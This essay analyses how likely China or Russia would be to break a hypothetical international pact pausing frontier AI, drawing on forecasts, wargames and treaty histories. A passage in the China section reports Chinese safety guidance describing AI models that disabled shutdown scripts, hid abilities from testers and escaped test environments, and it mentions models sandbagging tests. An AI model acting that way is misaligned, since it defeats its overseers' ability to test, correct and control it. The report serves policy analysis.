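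Most organisers publish a single figure, which depends on the formula they use to combine the experts' estimates. Suppose five experts give a hypothetical pact a 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% chance of being broken within ten years. The median is 20% and the mean is 31%. Some researchers prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 25%.

The organiser can also give better forecasters more weight. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, the experts also answer questions whose answers the organiser already knows, and those who do well count for more. If the expert who said 10% got half the total weight and the others shared the rest equally, the combined figure would be 23%. But the organiser has to choose the test questions, and an expert who knows how often states left treaties in the 1990s may have no special insight into what Beijing would do under an AI pact. Forecasters of artificial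 general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, already have this problem. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check its methods against.

An average can also conceal why experts disagree. In the 2025 essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage take opposite views of speed. Kreps thinks the main danger comes from a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals can do, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage thinks racing leads companies and countries to cut corners, with potentially catastrophic results. A long pause could make governments more suspicious and therefore more tempted to cheat if Kreps is right,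 but would relieve the pressure on them if Brundage is. If one expert put the risk of a breach at 60% and another at 20%, the mean of 40% would represent neither view. A negotiator would learn more from the disagreement, which suggests that a pause should come with very good information about what each side is doing. Sarma and colleagues also recommend structured disagreement over consensus.

### Forecasting platforms

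A forecasting platform is open to anyone who wants to take part, unlike an invited panel. Somebody writes a question with a deadline and rules for deciding the answer, and participants enter probabilities that they can change as news arrives. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), the platform Metaculus scores its forecasters once the answers are known and gives more weight in its combined prediction to those who have been accurate and well calibrated. For some projects, Metaculus also engages a selected team of Pro Forecasters.

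Forecasts can only be scored against outcomes that somebody can observe, which makes secret cheating hard to score. A question on whether a state will secretly exceed a training cap by 2036 would probably have to depend on whether credible evidence had appeared by then. In the decomposition above, the state has a 30% chance of trying to cheat but only a 12% chance of trying and getting caught, so a well-informed forecaster should answer 12%. Quoting the platform's 12% as the probability of cheating would understate that probability by more than half.

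Sarma and colleagues advise forecasters to ask conditional questions, since an official can learn little from a bare 20% about whether a given policy would change the risk. For a pact, the useful question is how likely a breach is under one set of inspection terms compared with another. But only one of the conditions can come true, so only the forecast for that condition can be scored. In a small Metaculus example, 11 forecasters put the chance of a US-China AI treaty at 1% if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and at 5% if it did neither. The first condition was met and no treaty followed, so the 1% could be scored, while Metaculus annulled the question behind the 5%. If governments never sign a pact, no forecast of who would break it can be scored either.

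### What the published numbers measure

Most published probabilities about AI pacts concern whether governments will agree to one. In early June 2026, before the September summit and the Shenzhen meeting, Metaculus showed a 9% chance that the United States and China would reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029.

Two older sets of forecasts cover a broader category, any treaty that controls or monitors AI development. In July 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) put the chance at 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040. In January 2025, 19 people answering another Metaculus question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be…*, put the chance that both countries would sign one by those years at 35%, 59% and 71%.

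Some of the gap may come from a change of opinion, and with only 19 forecasters, a few people could have moved the earlier figures a long way. The wording may matter too, because a government can sign a treaty without becoming a party to it. The United States, for example, signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 but has never ratified it. An analyst estimating who would defect should use the stricter wording, since a state that has only signed may not yet be bound by the treaty's main obligations.

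The deadlines also differ, but converting each forecast to a constant annual chance makes them comparable. The 9% for 2029 implies about 3.6% a year, and the 19% for 2030 about 4.6%. These rates are close, even though the first agreement would have to limit AI development and the second could merely monitor it. The 35% for 2030 implies 8.4% a year.

Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A puts the chance of the plan, or something like it, happening at 5–20%. Friedman, the critic who doubted its political feasibility, gave the range among its individual authors as 3–15%. The phrase "or something like it" may explain the difference, since it covers agreements that omit parts of the plan. Kokotajlo also put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the plan goes ahead. That isn't a defection probability either, because the AI could turn on its developers while every government was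 complying.

The Plan A team is fairly pessimistic about whether such a deal would last. A reply on the team's behalf in the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* gives about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or become significantly degraded before 2040, close to the 48% over ten years that Friedman cites. The same reply gives around a 10% chance that a covert project would reach the level of top human experts undetected by then.

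Multiplying the 50% by the 5–20% gives a 2.5–10% chance that something like Plan A happens and then fails by 2040. This is rough because a looser version of the deal might fail more often than the one in the scenario.

The probability that a pact collapses includes lawful withdrawals and excludes secret projects that nobody notices, so a 50% chance of collapse does not mean a 50% chance of defection.

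| Estimate | Event | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (Metaculus, June 2026) | US-China agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029 | Will there be a pact? |
| 19%, 30%, 40% (Metaculus, July 2025) | Both are party to an AI treaty by 2030, 2035, 2040 | Will there be a pact? |
| 35%, 59%, 71% (Metaculus, January 2025) | Both have signed an AI treaty by 2030, 2035, 2040 | Will there be a pact? |
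| 5–20% (Rodriguez and Cox) | Plan A or something like it happens | Will there be a pact? |
| About 50% (Plan A team) | The deal dissolves or badly degrades before 2040 | Will it survive? |
| About 10% (Plan A team) | A covert project reaches top-expert AI undetected before 2040 | Would a secret project succeed? |

None of these estimates gives the probability that China, Russia or any other named state would break a pact it had joined, and nobody can derive that probability from them. The 9% is low because forecasters doubt that the United States and China will reach an agreement, and it doesn't measure whether they would comply with one.

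Some figures in circulation are based on almost no information. A play-money prediction market on whether the US and China would release a joint statement committing to a shared AI safety benchmark by the end of 2027 showed 25%. It apparently had no traders, so the 25% may just be the market's opening value. Someone who read "markets give a 25% chance" in an article would have no way to know this.

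Text written by language models creates a similar problem. A chatbot asked how likely China is to break an AI pact may well give a percentage without drawing on a set of cases or a panel. If a website publishes that figure, other writers can then cite the website. Machine-drafted text can still have traceable figures. Three language models did the primary drafting of Sarma and colleagues' report for RAND, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. The report discloses this, and a reader can trace its figures to the surveys it cites. For any probability of defection, readers should be able to find out who gave it, when, and for exactly which event.

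### Wargames

In his reply to Sisson, Sun suggests that simulations may be more feasible than calculating probabilities, though nobody can foresee every scenario. In a wargame, people play governments or companies, make decisions in turn, and see how the others respond. Facilitators decide what happens next, sometimes by rolling dice.

*Intelligence Rising* is a game of this kind about the race to advanced AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two co-authors drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did challenges to their robustness. Races destabilised the simulated world, cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of events. They concluded that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. These findings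 are recurring themes from facilitators' experience, not a count of the agreements players signed and broke.

Even an exact count would be hard to use. Suppose players signed agreements in 20 games and broke 8 of them. The rate is 40%, with a 90% confidence interval of about 22% to 61%. That interval covers only the sampling error in estimating what similar players would do in the same game. The analyst wants to estimate what governments would do, and the interval doesn't account for how they might differ from players.

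Players in a wargame lose nothing if their country is bombed. They also know the game will end that day, so they have less reason to protect a reputation than a government that expects to deal with its rival for decades. Some may cheat because it makes the game more interesting. Others, particularly people who work on AI safety, may cooperate because they believe real governments should.

The designers' assumptions also affect the result. If the rules give a spy a one-in-six chance of finding a secret laboratory, players will probably hide more laboratories than if the chance is five in six. The rate of cheating would partly reflect a number the designers made up. Running the game another hundred times would narrow the confidence interval without correcting that number.

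Games are more useful for finding moves an analyst has overlooked than for estimating probabilities. If one team steals a rival's model instead of building its own, the analyst can add theft to her decomposition, though she will still have to estimate its probability another way. A designer could also run two versions of a game that differ only in their inspection rules. If players cheated half as often under the stricter rules, that would be some evidence that stricter inspection reduces cheating, though neither rate would be a forecast.

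### From numbers to words

Intelligence analysts often give ministers their conclusions in words rather than numbers, and readers interpret the same words very differently. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind the estimate, had meant about a 65% chance, but a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean a much lower one. Kent then asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to the phrase, what probability they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

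Kent proposed a standard vocabulary and described it in a 1964 essay. American agencies now follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets different ranges.

| Phrase | Kent (1964) | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | no entry | 80–95% |
| Probable, likely | 63–87% | 55–80% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% |
| Probably not, unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% |
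| Very unlikely | no entry | 5–20% |
| Almost certainly not, almost no chance | 2–12% | 1–5% |

Under the directive, the analyst with the invented decomposition could write that the state is "unlikely" to start a secret project (30%), or that there is "almost no chance" that it will gain a decisive advantage from one (2.7%). Allowing for the link between weak inspections and the temptation to cheat raises the second figure to 5.7%, which changes the wording to "very unlikely". A minister who saw only one of these phrases might confuse the chance of a secret project with the chance of a decisive advantage.

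A forecast also needs a clear deadline, even if a scale assigns probabilities to its words. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* predicts that a complete pause "will almost certainly fall apart within a few years (or decades)". If "almost certainly" means 95%, collapse within three years implies an annual risk of 63%, while collapse within thirty years implies 9.5%. A government that needed the pause for only five years might accept the lower risk, because the pact would have about a 61% chance of lasting that long, compared with under 1% at the higher risk.

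Directive 203 separates likelihood from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is, and tells analysts not to put both in the same sentence. "We have low confidence that Russia is unlikely to cheat" could mean that the evidence is poor, or that Russia may well cheat. An analyst could instead write that Russia is unlikely to break the hypothetical pact within ten years, then explain in a separate sentence that her confidence is low because she has only a few comparable treaties and no direct evidence of what Russia's leaders would do.

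## What raises or lowers the estimate for China?

There is no published forecast for China, so an analyst can start from the ten-year risk of about 33% that the nuclear treaties suggested for a hypothetical training cap. That rate reflects what Moscow did, so the analyst has to decide which facts about China should change it. Several of those facts could either raise or lower the estimate. For example, being second in AI gives China a reason to want a pause and also a reason to cheat during one.

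### Second place and scarce chips

Analysts told the Guardian in September 2026 that the United States still led in the most powerful models but China had narrowed the gap, according to Enikos' *Κίνα*, a Greek summary of the Guardian's report.

Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind American developers, meaning that they have reached the point the Americans reached six months ago. If China advances at 90% of the American pace, the gap widens to 9.6 months after three years of open racing. At 110% of the American pace, the gap narrows to 2.4 months. If both countries keep to a pause, it stays at six months. Beijing therefore gains from a pause if it expects to fall further behind without one, and loses if it expects to catch up.

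A secret Chinese project running at a quarter of the American pace would fall further behind every month in an open race, but during a pause it would catch up in two years. This makes cheating more attractive to China during a pause than in a race. However, China would need those two years just to reach the point where a secret American project would start, and inspectors could find the Chinese project in the meantime. Being behind probably slightly raises the estimated probability that China would defect. There is good evidence that China is behind, but claims about how Beijing expects the gap to change are mostly guesses based on public statements.

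Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia called AI a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing and said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause on American companies' terms, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). He told the Guardian that Beijing sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to make the American lead permanent.

China's shortage of advanced chips lowers the estimate for now. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes limited access to the best chips for training models, running them and testing their safety. A secret project would have to take chips from companies that already have too few. If a pact gave China legal access to foreign chips, China would also risk losing that access by cheating.

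Both effects weaken as China makes more of its own chips. Huawei has designed a system that links as many as 8,192 of its processors into one computer, and American sales records could not be used to count those processors. The risk of defection under a ten-year pact could therefore rise each year unless inspectors had access to Chinese chip factories. There is strong evidence that chips are scarce in China today, but nobody knows how long the scarcity will last.

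American export controls limit what China could build if it broke the pact, but they also make Beijing less inclined to trust the United States. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department released a rule on 15 November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in third countries' data centres. In its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, lists such controls among the dangers of AI and complains that "individual countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the global AI supply chain. In *Beijing Hits Back At Anthropic CEO's Call To Curb China's AI Development* (ETV Bharat, 2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to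 computing power.

### Would Beijing sign in order to cheat?

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg argue for a very high estimate in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). They write that Beijing favours AI arms control because it "intends to cheat", and because it is behind in both models and hardware, so it would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it sped up. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank sceptical of arms control, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies.

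Dodge and Hochberg's most persuasive point concerns enforcement. American courts and regulators would largely make American companies obey a treaty. In China the Communist Party stands above the courts, and Dodge and Hochberg expect it to ensure that Chinese companies don't comply. The treaty would then restrict the American side much more than the Chinese side. They say China has already treated trade agreements this way, taking access to foreign markets while shielding its own. They add that a violator keeps learning about the forbidden technology while the compliant side stops studying it. Inspectors, they argue, could not tell harmless AI from dangerous AI, since the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They put the likelihood that any treaty would limit advanced AI work in autocracies at "essentially zero".

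No calculation supports that last figure. The authors disclose that the language model Claude largely wrote the part of the article it comes from, using ideas they had developed in conversation with it. Their historical examples also come from other countries, Germany after Versailles and the Soviet Union. They cite no Chinese document or official describing a plan to break an AI pact.

Beijing's support for international AI rules is also weak evidence of its intentions. Suppose an analyst begins with a 30% chance that China would sign a pact intending to cheat. She thinks a government with that plan would call for international rules 90% of the time, and an honest one 70% of the time. The call raises her estimate only to 36%, because honest governments often make it too. Beijing's hostile response to American calls for a slowdown in September 2026 fits badly with the theory that it wants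 to stop the leader and then cheat, since a government with that plan should have welcomed the calls. Perhaps it was holding out for a slowdown without chip controls. If so, its support for arms control depends on the terms more than Dodge and Hochberg allow.

Their objection to inspections is weaker against a cap on training, which limits how many operations a developer uses rather than what people later do with the model. They say that computing time is not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", yet they recommend that Washington control cloud access and chips already in circulation, which would also require tracking computing power. They could fairly reply that export controls still hurt an adversary who partly evades them, while evasion of a treaty hurts whoever complies.

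David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, raised a narrower objection on Fox News. He said that China had "already rejected" a slowdown and that, unlike in the Cold War, nobody could check whether it kept an AI commitment. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

If Sacks is right, Washington should hesitate even if Beijing is sincere, because it would have no way to confirm that sincerity. A low cap like the one in the MIRI draft would be much harder to verify than Plan A. The Cold War comparison also leaves out that Moscow resisted intrusive inspections for decades before accepting them in the INF Treaty of 1987.

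China's domestic system partly supports both arguments. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that regulators can examine a company's training data and algorithms, but that no rule gives independent outsiders a continuing role inside a laboratory during development. Beijing has not proposed such a rule. Many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, which lets foreigners test those models but reveals nothing about secret projects. China has few independent journalists or courts, so a hidden data centre would face less domestic scrutiny there than in the United States.

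Limited scrutiny therefore raises the estimate. The evidence for it is strong on domestic rules but is a weaker guide to what Beijing would accept in a treaty. China has admitted International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors to civil nuclear sites, where they work alongside Chinese regulators who answer to the Party.

### What Beijing said about a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of frontier AI. He said this would require cooperation with China, but he also wanted to keep denying China advanced chips so that democracies would stay ahead.

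Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reported the foreign ministry's reply two days later. In English, the spokesman Guo Jiakun seems to dismiss the danger of AI. The Chinese wording in etnet's *中國外交部：散播人工智能威脅敘事不符合任何一方利益* (2026) is closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives", which could also refer to the claim that China is a threat. As Zhao pointed out, the reporter had asked about that claim as well as the slowdown, and Guo took no position on any particular way of pacing AI. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported that the next day Guo called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and for the United Nations to play the main role in governing it.

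State newspapers were less diplomatic. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China Daily saw a "coordinated play" by three American companies to preserve US dominance, and compared their proposal to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list (CNA, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*).

Senior scientists also rejected a slowdown, though they would accept some limits. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said at a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount." He would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, said that evidence and the market should determine the pace of development, but he called for mandatory incident reporting. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject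 Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* also notes that the status of the US-China dialogue had become unclear by then.

All this makes China less likely to sign a cap soon, but it has less bearing on whether China would break one. A government that planned to ignore a pact would have little reason to argue about its terms, so the rejection is weak evidence of good faith. However, if Beijing signed under pressure while its leading scientists still put development first, laboratories would look for loopholes from the start.

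Beijing's expectations about American behaviour raise the estimate. Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only once Washington had shown that safety rules bound its own companies. Trump was saying at the time that "whoever wins AI, wins". If the two countries are in a stag hunt, distrust of Washington could be enough to make Beijing race. Beijing's complaints about Washington are plentiful and well documented, but it would have reason to make them even if it did not believe them. Washington has more influence over these expectations than over any other factor in the estimate.

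### Fear of losing control

The best evidence for a lower estimate comes from Chinese safety guidance. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes how two earlier editions of the TC260 framework addressed this risk. In 2024 the committee said it could not rule out a future AI that acquired resources, copied itself and competed with humans for control. In 2025 it added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence.

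In the September 2026 edition, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, and broke out of test environments to attack real systems. It also calls for research into shared rules for catastrophic risks. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

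The same document describes innovation as the first priority, and no court enforces its guidance. Other official bodies sound less worried. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that general AI might escape control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. In February 2026, however, a think tank under the industry ministry added deception and loss of control to its safety tests, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

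"Control" can also mean the Party's control. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that state security minister Chen Yixin listed six risks from AI, including one to the country's political regime. Chen also warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. A minister with that fear might support a pact that restrained Anthropic, or might want an equally powerful Chinese model. Fear discourages cheating on a pact only if leaders think their own secret project could escape their control.

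Several prominent Chinese figures want to cooperate. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, said in September that the two governments "should go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI. Foreign minister Wang Yi said in October that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Wang's statement matters more because he is in office, but neither man offered a concession. Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently.

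The fear of losing control should lower the estimate somewhat. There is good evidence that officials recognise the danger, but little evidence that the leadership would sacrifice a military or economic advantage because of it.

China's military ambitions raise the estimate. Dodge and Hochberg argue that Beijing is building military and technological power for aims the United States opposes, including an invasion of Taiwan. They also note that, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude model in 2025 to automate most of a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. The campaign suggests that Chinese agencies will use advanced AI covertly when they have it, although it was not defection, since no AI pact forbade it.

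However, China's deputy representative at the United Nations has urged caution with military AI to avoid an arms race, and Xi agreed with President Biden in 2024 to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) calls this agreement the most significant result of the early bilateral talks. But it is easy to keep, because neither leader had much wish to let AI launch his country's nuclear weapons. The evidence of China's military ambition is strong, but it is less certain whether a training cap would hinder that ambition, because many military systems, such as drone guidance software, need far smaller models than the largest ones.

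### Five earlier promises

In September 2015, Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The deal didn't cover ordinary espionage and included no inspections. Break-ins by China-based groups fell sharply, but the security firm FireEye dated the decline from mid-2014, before the agreement, and attributed it partly to Chinese military reforms and American pressure. In November 2018, when the two countries were in a trade war, Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said China was well beyond the agreement's bounds. The next month, American prosecutors charged two men they linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations.

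China never joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, but in 1992 it promised to follow the group's guidelines. In 1993 the United States concluded that China had sent parts for its M-11 missile to Pakistan, and imposed sanctions. China maintained that the M-11 fell below the limit. A joint statement in 1994 closed that loophole by covering any missile inherently capable of carrying that payload that far. In 2000 China promised not to help other countries develop missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and in 2002 it issued export controls. Sales shifted from complete missiles to parts and materials, which Chinese companies went on selling to Pakistan and Iran. Outsiders often could not tell whether the Chinese government had approved these sales, tolerated them or did not know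 about them.

China's record on nuclear testing is good but disputed. It signed the test ban treaty in 1996 and has announced no test since that year. Like the United States, it has never ratified the treaty, which is not in force. The State Department raised doubts about activity at China's test site in 2020, and in February 2026 a senior official alleged that China had conducted a secret explosion in June 2020 and tried to muffle it. China denied the charge. The head of the international monitoring organisation said its network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test at that time, but the network can miss very small explosions.

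China openly defied a 2016 ruling on the South China Sea. A tribunal decided that China's claim to historic rights over most of the sea had no legal basis. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China had ratified, makes such awards binding. China refused to take part in the proceedings, argued that the tribunal lacked jurisdiction, and declared the award void. It has kept its claims and its artificial islands.

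In the January 2020 trade deal, China committed to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. The Peterson Institute calculates that China bought less than 60% of the promised total and none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic and the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX explain part of the shortfall. China did carry out some of the deal's other terms, such as opening its financial sector further.

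| Case | Could China hide a breach? | Did an outside body monitor it? | Closest equivalent under an AI pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-espionage, 2015 | Yes | No | A state agency trains a model in secret |
| Missile exports, from 1992 | Partly | No | A firm exceeds a numerical limit and disputes the measurement |
| Nuclear testing, from 1996 | Only small tests | Yes | A run small enough to escape detection |
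| South China Sea, 2016 | No | Not applicable | A party rejects the council's ruling on a disputed run |
| Trade deal, 2020 | No | Customs data were public | A party misses a target for registering its chips |

The cyber understanding is the closest match to what Dodge and Hochberg fear. The reward was foreign technology, China could deny involvement, and the United States had to rely on its own intelligence to detect violations. This suggests that a pact without inspectors might restrain Beijing for as long as punishment seemed likely, and perhaps not much longer. The testing moratorium looks more like a pact with inspectors. Even if the American allegation is true, the monitoring network has apparently kept China from anything larger than a very small explosion for thirty years, though China may also have had little need for big tests.

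The South China Sea case helps in judging how much a pact should rely on a tribunal to settle disputes with Beijing, but it provides almost no evidence about secret cheating. The trade deal is the weakest comparison, because China had promised to increase purchases that depended partly on prices, harvests and private buyers, and everyone could see the result.

An analyst who counts every accusation or shortfall as a breach finds five in five cases. If she counts only cases where the Chinese state secretly broke a promise it had accepted, she gets the cyber case and perhaps the early missile transfers, with the testing allegation unresolved. Neither count is a base rate, because people remember these five cases for having gone badly. She could instead estimate how much more likely such a record is for a state that would break a hypothetical training cap than for one that would keep it. If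 the record is twice as likely, a starting estimate of 33% rises to 50%, and if it is only a quarter more likely, the estimate rises to 38%. The smaller adjustment seems more defensible for a pact with inspectors, and the larger one for a pact without them.

### Breaches that Beijing did not order

The Party's control over companies should hardly move the estimate on its own, because it makes it easier both to enforce a pact and to organise a secret breach. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) argues that the Party "collapses the boundaries" between the state, the army and private business, and Beijing certainly can stop a company when it wants to. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of the financial firm Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. But watching every laboratory, cloud provider and chip seller in the country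 is harder than stopping one famous company, so Party control does not rule out accidental breaches.

*A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI and licences for models above a certain size. National regulators, independent of politicians, could stop training runs, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies. Enforcement could fail in China, where a regulator answers to the Party and faces pressure from ministries, provinces and favoured firms. It might overlook some underreported computing on one run, then a test on which a model had deliberately performed badly. A laboratory could end up well over the limit without anyone in Beijing having decided to break the treaty.

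Local governments would have their own reasons to help AI companies evade inspection. Officials' promotions depend heavily on growth and investment, and a successful AI company brings both, along with prestige. The speech-recognition company iFlytek does this for Anhui province, as do cloud computing centres for Guizhou. Officials might delay an inspection of such a company or control what the inspectors see. During a national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams.

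The same two provinces were involved in an actual treaty violation. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, had required China to stop making the chemical CFC-11 by 2010. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that global emissions had been rising for about five years. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced roughly half of the rise to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei, where manufacturers of insulating foam were using the banned chemical because it was cheap. Beijing cracked down, and emissions had fallen again by 2019. This is probably the best precedent for a breach of an AI pact that Beijing did not order. The central government seems to have meant to comply, and enforcement worked quickly once foreigners discovered that companies had been cheating for years. The same method of detection would not work for a hidden data centre, which releases no gas that a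 neighbouring country can measure.

Companies could also exploit the wording of a cap. A laboratory might train five models with 8 × 10²³ FLOP each, all below a limit of 10²⁴, and then merge them into one system trained with four times the limit. Weak internal oversight would make this easier. The Chinese retailer Pinduoduo released shopping apps that exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps, and nobody inside the company stopped it.

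Current Chinese law would not reliably catch such a run. As Zhao explained, the binding rules on generative AI apply mainly when a company offers a service to the public, whereas a training cap would apply long before then. China has no comprehensive AI law, and regulators have tended to enforce the existing rules through campaigns, strictly at some times and loosely at others. They have begun paying more attention to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that officials are drafting a mandatory safety standard for these agents.

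A treaty could compensate for some of these weaknesses. International inspectors could work with central government teams that bypass the provinces, like those used against air pollution. They could also give local officials equipment and training, which would let the inspectors observe what those officials were doing without openly accusing anyone. The Party committees inside many companies could report violations, if the leadership made that part of their job. None of this would help if Beijing itself changed its mind about the treaty once China could make enough advanced chips to do without foreign suppliers.

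Breaches ordered by Beijing and breaches by companies acting without permission need separate estimates, because the chance of an unauthorized breach grows with the number of companies. CNAS counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of breaking a hypothetical ten-year cap without permission, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so over the decade is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50%. If there is also an independent 20% chance that Beijing orders a breach in that time, the total chance of a breach is about 60%. Beijing would have ordered a breach in only a third of those cases, so a pact that collapsed at the first violation would usually end because a company had acted without permission.

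## What raises or lowers the estimate for Russia?

The starting estimate of 33% for a ten-year pact came from nuclear treaties that Moscow broke, so it fits Russia better than China. Russia has accepted no binding limit on frontier AI either, and the pact is still hypothetical. Russia can receive a high probability of defection and still get little attention in the design of a pact, because analysts also have to consider how much a Russian breach would matter.

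Suppose, with invented numbers, that Russia has a 50% chance of breaking a pact and would do 2 units of harm by breaking it, while China has a 25% chance and would do 40 units. The expected harm is 1 unit from Russia and 10 from China. A planner with few inspectors should send most of them to China, even though Russia is twice as likely to cheat.

The harm from Russia could be larger if other governments overreacted. If a Russian breach had a 10% chance of making the United States or China abandon the pact, causing 40 units of harm, the expected harm would rise from 1 unit to 3, and two-thirds of that total would come from the other governments' response.

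### How much AI Russia has

In late 2025, the best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users rate AI models, according to *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima. Stanford University ranked Russia's AI sector 28th out of 36. Russian AI companies raised about $30 million in venture capital in 2024, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, describes models such as GigaChat, from the state-owned bank Sberbank, as niche products sold mainly to the Russian state.

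Chips are the main constraint on Russia's AI development. Russia's imports of AI processors were 84% lower in 2024 than before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, To Vima reports. Its chipmakers hope to produce 28-nanometre chips at home by 2030, while American firms are already moving to 2-nanometre ones. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said in May 2026 that he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips. Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia's GigaChat AI model* (2026) reports that the bank has to compete for them with China's large internet companies.

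Russia could nevertheless clearly violate a very low cap, such as the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations, without coming anywhere near the most capable models. In 2021 the search company Yandex built a supercomputer, Chervonenkis, with about 1,600 Nvidia A100 chips, roughly equal to 500 H100s. At 40% of its theoretical speed, it would take about two months to perform 10²⁴ operations. Under Plan A, the same machine would have one 200,000th of the computing power of the visible research effort.

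### What Moscow hid and what it announced

Lists of broken Russian promises often group secret weapons programmes with treaties that Russia openly withdrew from. An AI pact would need inspectors to detect secret violations, and a plan for what the other parties do if Russia withdraws.

| Agreement | Moscow's conduct | Type | Moscow's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Secret Soviet programme; the US says Russia continues it | Covert violation | Admitted the Soviet programme in 1992, denies a current one |
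| INF Treaty | Developed and deployed the 9M729 missile | Covert violation | The missile's range was legal |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Nerve-agent poisonings in 2018 and 2020 | Covert violation | Denies both |
| Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE) | Stopped complying in 2007, left in 2023 | Open breach, then withdrawal | NATO states had not ratified an update |
| Open Skies | Restricted flights, left in 2021 | Open breach, then withdrawal | Restrictions were for safety; the US left first |
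| New START | Refused inspections in 2022, suspended the treaty in 2023 | Open breach | American hostility had undermined it |
| START I and the 2002 Moscow Treaty | Reduced its nuclear forces as promised | Compliance | Not applicable |

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best-established case of Moscow breaking an arms pact. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but President Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992.

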